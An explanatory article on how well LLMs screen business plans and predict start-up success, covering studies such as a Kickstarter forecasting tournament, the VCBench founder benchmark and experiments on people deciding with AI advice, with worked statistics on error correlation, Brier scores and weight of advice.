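Averaging doesn't fix an error that all the evaluators share. If each model's error has the same variance and any two models' errors have a correlation of c, the average of k models keeps this fraction of the variance:

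c + (1 − c)/k

If the errors of different models have a correlation of 0.6, averaging the scores of ten models still leaves 64% of a single model's error variance, and averaging a thousand leaves about 60%. If the errors were independent, averaging ten would leave 10%.

Some evidence suggests that different models share errors. Lukassen and his co-authors compared LLMs with "decision models", which return a probability instead of text, and found that both kinds tended to change their verdicts on the same items. Levina's *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* describes a preference for fashionable strategies, which could be another shared error. If so, a panel of five LLMs might agree on a plan just because it is fashionable.

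Disagreement between AI and judges can also be useful. Times Higher Education describes a 2023 university business plan competition where a tool from Valuer.AI picked out a biotechnology start-up that 200 judges had overlooked, and the start-up went on to win its category. That is a reason to give some rejected plans a second look, but it is one anecdote from a collaboration with the tool's maker, with no count of the tool's other picks. The win was also a human judgement, not a later outcome of the kind that Csaszar and colleagues used in their Kickstarter tournament.

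### A procedure for screening plans

An organiser who still wants AI to do the first sort can add a check at each step. None of these studies tested all the steps together, but each step addresses a fault that at least one of them found.

The organiser should fix the criteria before seeing any AI scores and describe what each mark means. In the scoring guide used by Hirota and colleagues, for example, the lowest mark for technical validity means that the technology doesn't suit the proposed use, and the highest means that it is ready for a production-level product. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research*, warn researchers against rewriting prompts until the results look right, and an organiser with a favourite plan could easily do the same. Removing the names of founders and universities prevents the model from rewarding prestige. The scoring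 has failed if a harmless rewording changes the ranking. A subtler sign of failure is that the marks for all the criteria rise and fall together, which may mean that the model has formed one overall impression and applied it to every criterion. A quick test is to ask about one criterion by itself and compare the mark with the one it received when all were scored together.

The next step is to score each plan repeatedly. For scoring on several criteria, Camuffo and colleagues recommend three to five wordings of the prompt, ten to fifteen runs and two models, which comes to 60 to 150 evaluations per plan if every combination gets the full number of runs. Their minimum is three wordings, five runs and one model. Setting the model's randomness to zero is a poor substitute, since answers can still vary and a single wording may carry its own bias. If a plan scores above the cut-off in some runs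 and below it in others, a person should read it, because an average of 61 against a cut-off of 60 means very little when the runs range from 50 to 70.

Comparing plans in pairs, in both orders, is best kept for those near the cut-off. Comparing all 731 plans from the business school this way would take 533,630 comparisons, while forty borderline plans would take 1,560. If the verdict changes much more often after a swap than when the same prompt is simply sent again, order is affecting the result. Telling the model to ignore the order isn't enough. All eight decision models that Lukassen and his co-authors tested showed order bias despite that instruction. These models cost far less to run than LLMs, so organisers with thousands of plans may be tempted to use them.

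Scoring plans with models from several developers exposes errors that only one developer's model makes. A person should review any plan on which the models disagree. The organiser learns less from agreement, because the models may share an error. Developers also update their models, so it's worth rescoring a fixed set of old plans before each round. If those scores have changed, the old cut-off no longer represents the same standard.

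Finally, people should read a random sample of the rejected plans, mixed with accepted ones. They shouldn't see the AI scores, since a recommendation can influence the person checking it. Each plan needs at least two readers, because single judges agreed so little in the competition study. If the readers would advance rejected plans about as often as accepted ones, the AI sorting has added nothing by their standard. Even if they find nothing promising in a random 60 of 400 rejected plans, the share of promising plans among all the rejects could still be as high as 5%, or about 20 plans.

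## Predicting which ventures will succeed

Only later events can show whether a high-scoring plan was good. Csaszar and colleagues therefore asked people and 19 LLMs to forecast the final totals for projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter. Kickstarter is a crowdfunding website where people pledge money towards new products, usually in return for one of the first units.

### The Kickstarter tournament

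The researchers chose 30 American technology projects that were still collecting pledges, had goals of at least $10,000 and had launched after every model's training cutoff. They included a modular vacuum cleaner, a ring for controlling a computer and an app for finding basketball games. GPT-5 condensed each campaign page into about 500 words, leaving out the project's name, the platform, the goal and the money pledged so far. Google searches for details from the summaries rarely turned up the original pages.

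Each model read two summaries at a time, wrote an analysis of about 300 words and predicted which project would raise more money. The 30 projects made 435 pairs, and each model compared every pair in both orders, so it made 870 comparisons. A project's rank depended on how many of its 58 comparisons it won.

For comparison, 346 employed American managers answered the same question online. Each judged only three pairs, for $7.50 and a chance of a bonus, and the researchers combined all the answers into one ranking. Hidden text in the summaries and a check on typing speed helped catch anyone who used a chatbot. Three investors ranked the full set on paper while on camera. All were current students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme and had worked in fields such as investment banking, consulting and venture capital.

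| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 |
| Average of the 19 models | 0.51 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Second investor | 0.36 |
| Grok 4 Fast without reasoning (weakest model) | 0.25 |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 |
| Third investor | 0.04 |

Gemini put 79% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for the best investor, 56% for the managers and 50% expected from guessing. Twelve of the models beat the best investor. A model's general ability did not reliably predict how well it would do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both finished behind two of the investors, while Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 0.55.

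Combining forecasters rarely helped. Averaging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave 0.67, and blending the three best models gave about 0.69, both worse than Gemini alone. Gemini and GPT-5 mini together reached 0.77, but a gain of 0.03 on 30 projects could easily be luck. The "human-AI teams" were only averaged rankings, since nobody saw a model's forecast before making their own.

Running a cheap model many times didn't make up for its weaknesses. On a second set of projects, the researchers ran four of the cheaper models ten times each and added up the results. Three improved slightly, but Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.46 to 0.30, so the average barely changed.

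### What 30 projects can show

A correlation based on 30 projects is a rough estimate. To find its margin of error, statisticians first convert the correlation r to another scale:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

On that scale, a 95% interval for a rank correlation extends about 1.96 × 1.03/√(n − 3) in each direction, or 0.39 for 30 projects. Gemini's correlation of 0.74 becomes 0.95, with an interval of 0.56 to 1.34, which converts back to correlations of 0.51 to 0.87. The same calculation for the best investor's 0.45 gives 0.10 to 0.70. Estimating Gemini's correlation to within about 0.05 would take roughly 340 projects.

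The overlap between the two intervals doesn't settle whether Gemini was better, because both forecasters ranked the same projects and a surprise hit could lower both scores. Csaszar and colleagues therefore resampled the 30 projects 10,000 times and measured the gap each time. The gap of 0.29 between Gemini and the best investor had a p-value of 0.063, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05 but below the looser 0.10 they used. The gap between Gemini and the managers was much clearer, at 0.55 with a p-value of 0.001.

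Gemini's score also looks better because it was the highest of 19. If all the models were equally good, with a true correlation of 0.51, and their errors were independent, luck would raise the top score to about 0.73 on average, almost exactly what Gemini achieved. In practice, models share many errors, which reduces the effect of luck. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, the expected top score would be about 0.66. The best investor's score was also partly due to luck, but it was the highest of only three. Comparing averages avoids this problem, and the models averaged 0.51 against 0.28 for the investors.

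The second set, of 26 projects, is a better check. Gemini scored about 0.65 on it, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 0.69, the same as before. GPT-5 mini dropped from 0.71 to 0.49. The 19 models averaged about 0.50, so their skill seems real, though it's unclear which is best. No people took part in this round, so it can't confirm the gap between models and humans.

Csaszar and colleagues compared the models with people and with chance, but a simple rule would also have done well. Kickstarter's backers strongly preferred physical products to software. Ranking all 13 physical products above all 17 apps, websites and programs, without ordering the projects within either group, gives a correlation of 0.63 with the published results. That is higher than every human forecaster and all but five of the models achieved. The same rule gives 0.58 on the second set.

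A rule proposed after the results are known has an unfair advantage, but this one worked on both sets, which suggests that it isn't a fluke. Much of the models' lead may therefore come from identifying the kinds of products that sell on Kickstarter, and less from telling good gadgets from bad ones. The five best models beat the rule on the first set, so they probably used more than product type.

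### Money pledged as a measure of success

Kickstarter collects pledges only if a project reaches its goal, and 11 of the 30 projects did. The ranking still counts a project with $35 in pledges as more successful than one with $10. In 39% of the pairs, neither project received any money.

At the other extreme, the ring and the vacuum cleaner attracted 69% of all the money pledged. An investor would care much more about finding those two than about ranking the rest. The researchers scored each forecaster by dividing the money raised by its top five picks by the money raised by the true top five. The ring and the vacuum cleaner raised 78% of the true top five's total, so a forecaster's score depends mostly on whether it picked both.

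The managers picked both, and their top five captured 85% of the possible money, even though their correlation was only 0.19. The best investor captured 50%, and eleven of the models captured more than 83%. On this measure, the closest to an investor's interests, a crowd of managers did about as well as the good models.

A company that takes $480,000 in advance orders still has to make and ship the product, perhaps at a loss. What appeals to Kickstarter's backers may also matter little for a company like the refrigerator-sensor start-up, whose hospital customers buy through procurement departments.

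Professionals who launch crowdfunding campaigns for a living would be a harder test for the models than these human forecasters were. The researchers didn't select the investors for experience with crowdfunding, and everyone worked from text without the photographs and videos that backers see. The managers' ranking also combined the judgements of hundreds of people with different standards, whereas each model made all 870 of its judgements itself.

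Several models from 2025 were better than the managers in the study, and probably better than the investors, at ranking Kickstarter projects from written summaries. Smelser (2026) goes further than this evidence supports in *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, the University of Michigan's account of the study, by describing AI as beginning to surpass people at predicting the success of new ventures.

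Nobody appears to have published a similar tournament with the models of late 2026. Newer models may well do better, because among the 19 tested, those with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning, tended to forecast more accurately. The exam scores accounted for about a third of the variation in accuracy between models.

### Tests on companies whose fate is known

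Kickstarter campaigns end within weeks, but a start-up may take eight to twelve years to reach a stock-market listing. Most researchers therefore test models on past companies and have to prevent the models from recognising them.

The most careful attempt is *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark made partly by a venture investor's research arm. It contains profiles of 9,000 founders, mostly of American companies started between 2010 and 2018. Models had to predict from a founder's education and career whether the company would succeed, defined as raising more than $500 million, or being sold or listed at a valuation above that. About 810 founders, or 9%, had companies that met this standard.

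In an early experiment, OpenAI's o3 was given a profile without names, searched the web and identified the founder in under two minutes, because the profile mentioned a job at a "consumer genomics unicorn" and few people fitted the rest of the description. In response, the researchers removed names, places and dates, replaced universities with their world rankings and grouped job lengths into ranges. They then asked models to name 300 of the successful founders.

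| Model trying to identify founders | Before full anonymisation | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 77.0% | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 without web search | 17.2% | 1.3% |

Hiding founders' identities also made the models' predictions look less accurate. When GPT-4o saw profiles with only the founder's name removed, 45.8% of the founders it picked had succeeded, compared with 29.1% when it saw the anonymised profiles. Some of the drop may come from losing useful details, such as which university a founder attended, but Chen and colleagues suspect that more of it comes from the model no longer recognising the founders.

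Even perfectly anonymous profiles wouldn't test foresight, because they still name the industry. The training data of a 2024 model includes information about which industries produced billion-dollar companies in the previous decade, which an investor in 2012 had to guess.

The models also differed greatly in how many founders they picked. GPT-4o's 29.1% is its precision, the share of its picks that succeeded. Its recall, the share of all successful founders that it picked, was 16.2%. It picked about 450 of the 9,000 founders, including about 131 who succeeded, and missed almost 680 other successful founders. GPT-5 had a higher precision, 53.7%, but its recall was only 4.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a recall of 69.1% by picking nearly half the founders.

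GPT-4o's precision was 3.2 times the benchmark's 9% success rate. According to Chen and colleagues, leading venture capital firms manage 2.9 times the rate for the real market, where only 1.9% of start-ups succeed on this scale. But such multiples change with the success rate. GPT-4o picked 16.2% of the successful founders and, by mistake, about 3.9% of the unsuccessful ones. If it did the same in the real market, its precision would be

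(0.019 × 0.162)/(0.019 × 0.162 + 0.981 × 0.039) = 7.4%

The leading firms' figure is 5.6%, so this correction favours the model. But other differences make the comparison unreliable. Venture firms can back only companies that want their money, and their advice and reputation may help those companies succeed. The benchmark also seems to leave out moderate successes, such as a company sold for $100 million, which would make winners easier to tell from failures than they are in practice.

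*Generative AI-powered venture screening* (Vismara and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM agent with a human analyst at sorting ventures into groups of similar companies, but didn't test whether either could predict success. The agent's groups had a silhouette score of 0.35 and the analyst's 0.37. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when each company resembles its own group more than the nearest other group. The agent did 70% better on a second measure, of how compact and well separated the groups were. Such grouping could help an investor who wants to read all the medical-device companies together, but a group of similar companies may still include both good and bad ones.

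Whether AI or people predict better may depend on the outcome being predicted. According to the Strategy Science (2026) conference programme, Katila, Li and colleagues studied 981 high-technology start-ups in a Beijing competition. Five experts, including venture capitalists, entrepreneurs and university staff, scored each start-up. GPT-4o and DeepSeek, playing similar roles, also scored each one five times. AI was better at predicting growth, measured by job postings, while the human experts were better at predicting innovativeness, measured by patents.

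The programme doesn't give the size of either advantage or establish whether the models could have learned the outcomes in training. The split fits the 2024 competition study, in which GPT-3.5 agreed least with investors about innovation. An investor who wants both growth and new technology might use AI for advice on growth and pay a specialist to judge the technology. Job advertisements and patents are both imperfect measures, since a company may never fill the jobs or sell the inventions.

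### Predicting reactions to acquisitions

Large companies face a similar choice when they decide which companies to buy. Qu, Kumar and Tong (2026), in *The Role of Predictions in Acquisition Decision Making*, tried to predict how the stock market would react to such deals. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, instead of an LLM. They trained it on 10,590 American acquisitions completed between 1976 and May 2012 and tested it on 2,647 later ones.

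The model predicted the buyer's abnormal return, which is the change in its share price over three days beyond what the wider market's movement would explain. Its inputs were 286 facts about each deal and its context. The most useful were the size of the deal relative to the buyer, whether the target's shares traded publicly, and how much of the price the buyer paid in its own shares.

The model explained 55% of the variation in the deals it had learned from, but only 4.1% in the later deals used to test it. It correctly predicted whether the share price would rise or fall, relative to expectations, in 57.8% of the 2,647 test deals. Predicting a rise every time would have been correct in 57.6%, or five fewer deals. Qu and colleagues instead compare the model's accuracy with the 50% expected from coin-flipping and with the 51.8% of earlier deals that had positive reactions.

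Its predictions were still somewhat informative. Investors reacted positively to 60% of the deals for which it predicted a positive reaction and 50% of the others. The researchers calculated that skipping the 683 deals with negative predictions would have raised the buyers' combined gain from $67.5 billion to $80.9 billion. A few very large deals can dominate such a total, so it is less reliable than it seems. A three-day price movement also reflects only investors' opinion of a deal, and they may be wrong about whether it will work. Even a weak forecast can be useful when the stakes are large, provided that someone first checks it against the simplest alternative.

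### How a fund can run its own test

A fund can test an AI model on its own deals by keeping a forecast log. Each entry needs a date, a question with a clear answer and a deadline. For example, "Will the company raise at least $1 million from a new outside investor within 18 months?" is specific enough for two people to agree on the answer later, while "Will this company do well?" is too vague. The log should also record the model's version, the prompt and the documents it was given. A partner should write down a forecast before seeing the model's, and nobody should be able to edit either forecast afterwards.

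The fund then needs a base rate, which is how often the event happened among similar companies in the past. Suppose 40% of the companies it considered in earlier years raised such a round. A forecaster is useful only if their forecasts are more accurate than answering "40%" for every company.

The Brier score measures how far forecasts were from what happened. For each deal, the outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The fund subtracts the outcome from the forecast, squares the difference and averages the squares over all deals. A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. The example below uses five invented deals, with squared errors in brackets.

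| Company | Raised the round? | Base rate | Partner | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator sensors | Yes | 0.4 (0.36) | 0.9 (0.01) | 0.7 (0.09) |
| Payroll software | No | 0.4 (0.16) | 0.6 (0.36) | 0.3 (0.09) |
| Pet insurance | No | 0.4 (0.16) | 0.1 (0.01) | 0.2 (0.04) |
| Battery recycling | Yes | 0.4 (0.36) | 0.3 (0.49) | 0.6 (0.16) |
| Language lessons | No | 0.4 (0.16) | 0.4 (0.16) | 0.5 (0.25) |
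| **Brier score** | | **0.240** | **0.206** | **0.126** |

The AI's large lead over the partner, who only just beats the base rate, depends on a single outcome. If the battery company had failed to raise its round, the partner would have scored better, at 0.126 against the AI's 0.166. With errors that vary this much, the fund would need about 400 deals before a true gap of 0.02 was twice its standard error. It should therefore log every company it seriously considers, including those it turns down, so that it has more data and can check whether its rejections were right.

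The score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The second part is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance, so a forecast that is too high or too low makes the expected score worse.

A fund with a small forecast log will learn little from predicting very rare events. If 1.9% of companies become huge successes, a forecaster who answers "1.9%" every time gets an excellent Brier score of about 0.019 without identifying any winners. The fund will learn more from forecasting a milestone that about a third or half of companies reach within two years, even if it cares most about the rare successes. It can record its forecasts of those separately, though it will need many years to judge them.

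Investing also changes the outcome, because a company with the fund's money and contacts may find it easier to raise its next round. The partner and the model can therefore each give two forecasts, one assuming that the fund invests and one assuming that it doesn't, and the fund later scores the one that applies. The difference between the two forecasts is the predicted effect of the fund's involvement. The fund can't check that prediction directly from the log, because it sees only one of the two outcomes for each company.

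## Whether people decide better with an AI assistant

Most people who use AI for a decision ask a chatbot questions, read the answers and then make up their own minds. The Kickstarter tournament didn't test how well this works, because its "human-AI teams" were averages of separate human and AI rankings. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, 2026) tested it by asking people to pick the more promising of two start-ups, with or without a chatbot.

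### A water bottle, a charger and a time limit

Both companies had run Kickstarter campaigns in 2023. Vitaloop, which makes a water bottle with a built-in filter, reached its funding goal, delivered on time and later sold through ordinary shops. Tidee, which designed a charging and storage unit for power sockets, did none of these. The 348 participants came from an online panel, and all had held jobs with responsibility for business strategy. They watched each company's pitch video, listed pros and cons as an investor would, weighted each point from 0 to 7 and chose a company.

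The researchers randomly assigned people to work with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The chatbot had transcripts of the videos, and the researchers had checked that it had no other information about the companies. They also gave some participants only three minutes per company, including the time to watch the video, and 20 seconds to choose.

| Share who chose the right company | Without AI | With AI |
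|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 62.1% of 87 people | 65.9% of 85 |
| Time limit | 54.3% of 105 | 64.8% of 71 |
| Both together | 57.8% of 192 | 65.4% of 156 |

AI users did better in both rows, but neither difference was statistically significant. Combining the rows gives a gap of 7.6 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.578 × 0.422/192 + 0.654 × 0.346/156) = 0.052

or 5.2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to +17.8 points. The chatbot may have made people slightly worse at choosing, or it may have made them much better.

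### How many people it takes to find an effect

Researchers usually want a sample large enough to give them an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If the share of correct choices is p₁ without AI and p₂ with it, the number of people needed in each group is about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%, a study needs about 350 people per group. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% takes nearly 1,500 per group. If AI had raised accuracy from 60% to 70%, a comparison of 192 people with 156 would have had about an even chance of detecting it. Kanis and colleagues compared the groups separately with and without a time limit, which reduced the chance to about 40% for each comparison.

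The researchers had planned for an effect of half a standard deviation. For a choice that people get right about 60% of the time, that means a rise to more than 80%, which would be a large improvement for any adviser to produce. The study therefore doesn't establish that AI has no effect. Larger experiments are possible. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes a randomised experiment with 976 managers, who worked with an AI system built for strategy, with general-purpose AI or without AI. It tested how each condition affected their reasoning, beliefs and strategies.

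Everyone also judged the same two companies, a problem that more participants would not have solved. If GPT-4o's comments happened to favour the bottle, its users would appear to choose well, but the same model might favour the wrong company in another pair. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a milk frother and an electric wagon, AI users under a time limit did choose significantly better. The study also didn't test GPT-4o alone, so it can't show whether participants would have done better by asking the chatbot to choose.

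The researchers also excluded 37% of the time-limited AI group, mostly for failing to complete the task properly or not using the chatbot, compared with less than 8% of each other group. People who struggle to use a chatbot in three minutes may also make worse decisions, so excluding them could make AI look more helpful than it was. With everyone included, the gap under time pressure shrinks from about 10 points to 7.

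### Longer lists, similar choices

The chatbot changed what people considered. The researchers sorted the pros and cons into ten categories for each company, such as market size, costs and ease of copying, for a total of 20. Without a time limit, AI users covered 9.4 categories on average and people working alone covered 4.1, but AI users made fewer points within each category (1.6 compared with 2.4). With the time limit, the difference in breadth was much smaller, with AI users covering 4.2 categories and the others 3.2.

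The experiment's design caused some of this increase. The researchers had told the chatbot to answer any request for pros and cons with ten of each, labelled with the same categories they later counted, so anyone who copied its list would score very high on breadth. But the lists also drew attention to things people tend to miss. When there was no time limit, points about matters other than customers and marketing, such as rivals, costs and funding, rose from 17% to 42% of the total.

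One list that the chatbot wrote about Tidee suggests why more factors didn't lead to clearly better choices. The list includes crowdfunding as a strength, because it showed early interest, and as a weakness, because the company relied on it. It also includes the scope for repeat purchases as a pro and the limited sources of revenue as a con. The weights of the ten pros add up to 57 and those of the ten cons to 56, so a participant who took the whole list seriously would have had hardly any more reason to choose either company. This is only one example, but an investor can easily check a chatbot's list for the same fault by asking which points would apply to almost any start-up.

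AI users' lists were further from the average list of all participants in the experiment, but this is compatible with the evidence that AI makes people's ideas more alike. The average included everyone who had worked alone and written about fewer categories, so a much longer list would be far from it even if all the AI users had written the same thing.

AI users also reported more information overload, by 0.6 to 0.7 SD, and felt about half an SD less ownership of their lists and their decision. They felt more rushed even when they had unlimited time. They remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves, which could make it harder for a founder to defend her choice of market to investors without the chatbot.

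### Consultants who followed GPT-4 to the wrong answer

An earlier experiment at Boston Consulting Group shows that an AI assistant can make skilled people perform worse. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which involved 758 of the firm's consultants and the April 2023 version of GPT-4. It appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and in a journal in March 2026.

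About half of the consultants developed ideas for a new shoe and plans to sell it. Those with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their answers more than 30% higher. The other 373 consultants advised a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. Their spreadsheet looked complete, but they also had notes from interviews with company insiders, and the notes contained details that changed the answer. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4, given the instructions and all the material, would reach the wrong conclusion.

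| Group | Correct | Average time | Coherence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and advice on prompting | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

If AI never turned a wrong answer into a right one, using it led about 16% of the consultants who would otherwise have been right to a wrong answer, and 29% in the group given advice on prompting. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) attributes the errors to over-reliance, meaning consultants accepted GPT-4's analysis when their own would have been better. The group given prompting advice was the least accurate and the quickest to finish, possibly because the advice made the consultants more confident in the tool. However, the difference between the two AI groups was significant only at the looser 10% level.

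The less accurate a group was, the higher its recommendations scored in the last column of the table. Graders who didn't know the right answer scored how clear, persuasive and well supported each recommendation was, and they preferred those written with AI even when they were wrong. A chief executive reading these recommendations would have found the least accurate group the most convincing. The same could happen to an investment committee that reads a partner's AI-assisted memo without seeing the spreadsheet behind it.

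These figures don't show how often AI misleads people in general, because the researchers chose a single task on which GPT-4 would fail. They are also an outdated guide to which tasks AI gets wrong. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that any task may come within a new model's abilities. A model from late 2026 might well notice the details in the interview notes, and consultants who followed it would then do better than those working alone. The finding more likely to last is that experienced people, doing work much like their daily jobs, couldn't tell that GPT-4 would get the brand case wrong, which looked no harder than the shoe task it handled well.

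### Asking ChatGPT or asking colleagues

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment published by Harvard Business Review. More than 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price a month ahead. Some then consulted ChatGPT, while others discussed the question with their peers. Those who used ChatGPT made less accurate forecasts and were more optimistic and overconfident than those who talked to peers.

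How language models read price charts may explain part of this. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that LLMs' forecasts of a share's short-term return extend the recent trend, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic and their ranges too narrow. Nvidia's price had risen a lot before the experiment, so a model that extends trends would encourage people to expect further rises.

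The ChatGPT users' optimism about Nvidia might have made their forecasts more accurate than the others' in a month when the share price rose sharply. Several hundred forecasts of the same share also don't count as several hundred separate tests of judgement. A share price is an unusual thing to forecast, because it already reflects what thousands of investors know. Choosing a market for a new product depends on facts that few people have, and a chatbot that helps to organise those facts may be more useful for that decision.

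The executives who used ChatGPT may have done worse than they would have alone, or those who talked with peers may have done better. At Procter & Gamble, AI helped people working alone at least as much as a colleague did, but they were developing products rather than making forecasts. The experiment with executives gives a partner with a spare hour before a decision a modest reason to talk to sceptical colleagues, especially about how far a recent boom will go.

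### When a person and AI together beat both

In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI usually did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the analysis found that when people were better than the AI, the two together beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

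MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* gives an example of each. The last column of the table below is a calculation of how often at least one of them, the human or the AI, would be right if their errors were unrelated.

| Task | Person | AI | Together | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

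The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so the different results came mainly from the people. With the AI's help, bird experts got most of the way to 95%, the accuracy they would have reached by choosing the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it. People judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance on their own, and with the AI's help they were still less accurate than the AI alone. Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, suggests that someone who is better than the AI at a task is also better at knowing when to trust it.

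The 2024 analysis covered mostly older AI, but the 2026 update, on generative AI, found a related pattern. AI improved people's performance most where it was better than they were, which was mainly in making decisions. People and AI were about equally good at creating something. This fits how the two kinds of task differ. A founder drafting a business plan can keep the best parts of two versions, but a founder choosing a market has to accept one answer and reject the other.

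In the update, people also gained more from AI when it explained its answers, and when experiments gave the person and the AI different parts of the work. Dividing the work also brought the combination closer to outperforming both the person and the AI working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as leads for future experiments, because studies that divide the work may differ in other ways too. Participants from online crowd-work sites benefited less from AI than others did. The people who judged Vitaloop and Tidee were paid £3.50 each through an online panel, so founders with their own money at stake might gain more.

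The measured shortfall is probably slightly too large. In each experiment the researchers compared the human-AI combination with whichever scored higher alone, the person or the AI, and the higher of two noisy scores is partly luck. If the two were equally good and each score came from 50 people or runs, luck alone would make the combination look about 0.08 SD worse than the higher scorer, which is too little to explain the 0.35 SD shortfall in the 2026 update. Removing the eight most unusual of the 54 experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20 SD, which is still clearly different from zero.

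### Overriding the wrong cases

An investor who gets good advice from an AI can still choose worse than the AI would alone, because she may reject the advice when it is right. Suppose she makes 100 choices, each between two companies. She would pick the better company 60 times on her own, and the AI picks it 75 times. After reading the AI's advice, she overrides it 15 times, usually because she found the founder unconvincing.

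| | AI was wrong (25 choices) | AI was right (75 choices) |
|---|---|---|
| She overrides it | 5 become right | 10 become wrong |
| She accepts it | 20 stay wrong | 65 stay right |

She ends up with 70 right answers, which is ten more than she would have had alone and five fewer than the AI.

Her overrides weren't random. A third of them corrected a mistake, whereas picking choices to override at random would have corrected one only a quarter of the time. But with two options, every override either corrects a mistake or creates one. If a is the AI's accuracy, o the share of choices she overrides and w the share of overrides that are justified, her accuracy is

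a + o × (2w − 1)

For the investor, that is 0.75 + 0.15 × (0.67 − 1), or 0.70. Overriding helps only if w is more than half. With more than two options, w must be higher still, because she may replace one wrong answer with another.

The stronger the AI, the harder it is to find its mistakes. If it were right 95 times in 100, the investor could correct all five of its errors and still do worse than the AI alone by overriding ten of its correct answers, finishing with 90 right. Findings that people improve on an AI's advice may therefore go out of date as models improve, even if people's judgement stays the same.

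She would do better to override the AI only when she has information it lacks, such as a customer telling her that the company's largest contract is about to end. If she made six such overrides and five were justified, she would get 79 right, more than she or the AI would alone. An unconvincing founder is a weaker reason to override, because a pitch may reveal little about the business and she was using the same impressions when she got only 60 right. None of these experiments tested this rule for investors, but it follows from the arithmetic if the private information predicts success.

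### Combining answers without choosing between them

Averaging a person's judgment with an AI's avoids having to decide each time which to trust, and it works best when the two make different errors. In a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone. The people and the AI made systematically different mistakes, which tended to cancel out.

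For two forecasters, a simple average has a smaller typical error than the better one alone if

1 + k² + 2ck < 4

where k is the weaker forecaster's typical error divided by the stronger one's and c is the correlation between their errors. When the errors are unrelated, averaging helps as long as the weaker forecaster's typical error is less than 1.73 times the stronger one's. When their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the limit falls to 1.23 times. An investor who reads the AI's forecast before making her own will probably repeat some of its errors, which raises c and makes averaging less useful. That is why the partner's forecast should go into the log first.

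A fund that already keeps a forecast log can also record the model's recommendation, the partner's final choice and the reason for any override. It can later count how many overrides were justified.

A fund needs many overrides to judge a partner's record. A partner whose overrides are right half the time would still have 5 or fewer justified overrides out of 15 in about 15% of such samples. The fund would need about 70 overrides for an 80% chance of telling a partner who is right a third of the time from one who is right half the time. It may learn something sooner by sorting the overrides by reason. If those based on a call to a customer mostly turn out well and those based on a founder's manner mostly don't, the fund has a provisional rule to test on the next set of deals.

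## Why decision-makers follow or ignore AI advice

An investor who does worse than the AI she consulted may have trusted it too little or at the wrong moments. You can't tell which from her final score, so researchers record a person's judgment before she sees the advice and compare it with her decision afterwards.

### How far advice moves an estimate

For numbers such as a valuation, researchers use a measure called weight of advice:

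weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate)

Suppose an investor thinks the refrigerator-sensor company is worth $4 million. An LLM suggests $6 million, and she settles on $4.5 million. Her weight of advice is (4.5 − 4)/(6 − 4), or 0.25, because she moved a quarter of the way to the LLM's estimate. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) cites studies in which algorithmic advice had a weight of 25% to 30% in a manager's final decision.

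Whether that is too little depends on how accurate the adviser is. If her errors and the AI's are unrelated, with typical sizes s for hers and t for the AI's, the most accurate mixture gives the advice a weight of

s²/(s² + t²)

Giving advice a weight of 0.25 to 0.30 makes sense when the adviser's typical error is about 1.5 to 1.7 times the decision-maker's own. If the AI's typical error is only half of hers, the weight should be 0.8. If their errors also have a correlation of 0.5, she should give the AI's estimate a weight of 1, because mixing in her own would no longer make it more accurate.

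The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula's denominator is zero. This matters with chatbots. If an investor tells a model that a company is worth $4 million and it answers "$4 million", the formula can't measure the effect of that advice, though she may feel much surer of her figure.

### Good advice and bad advice

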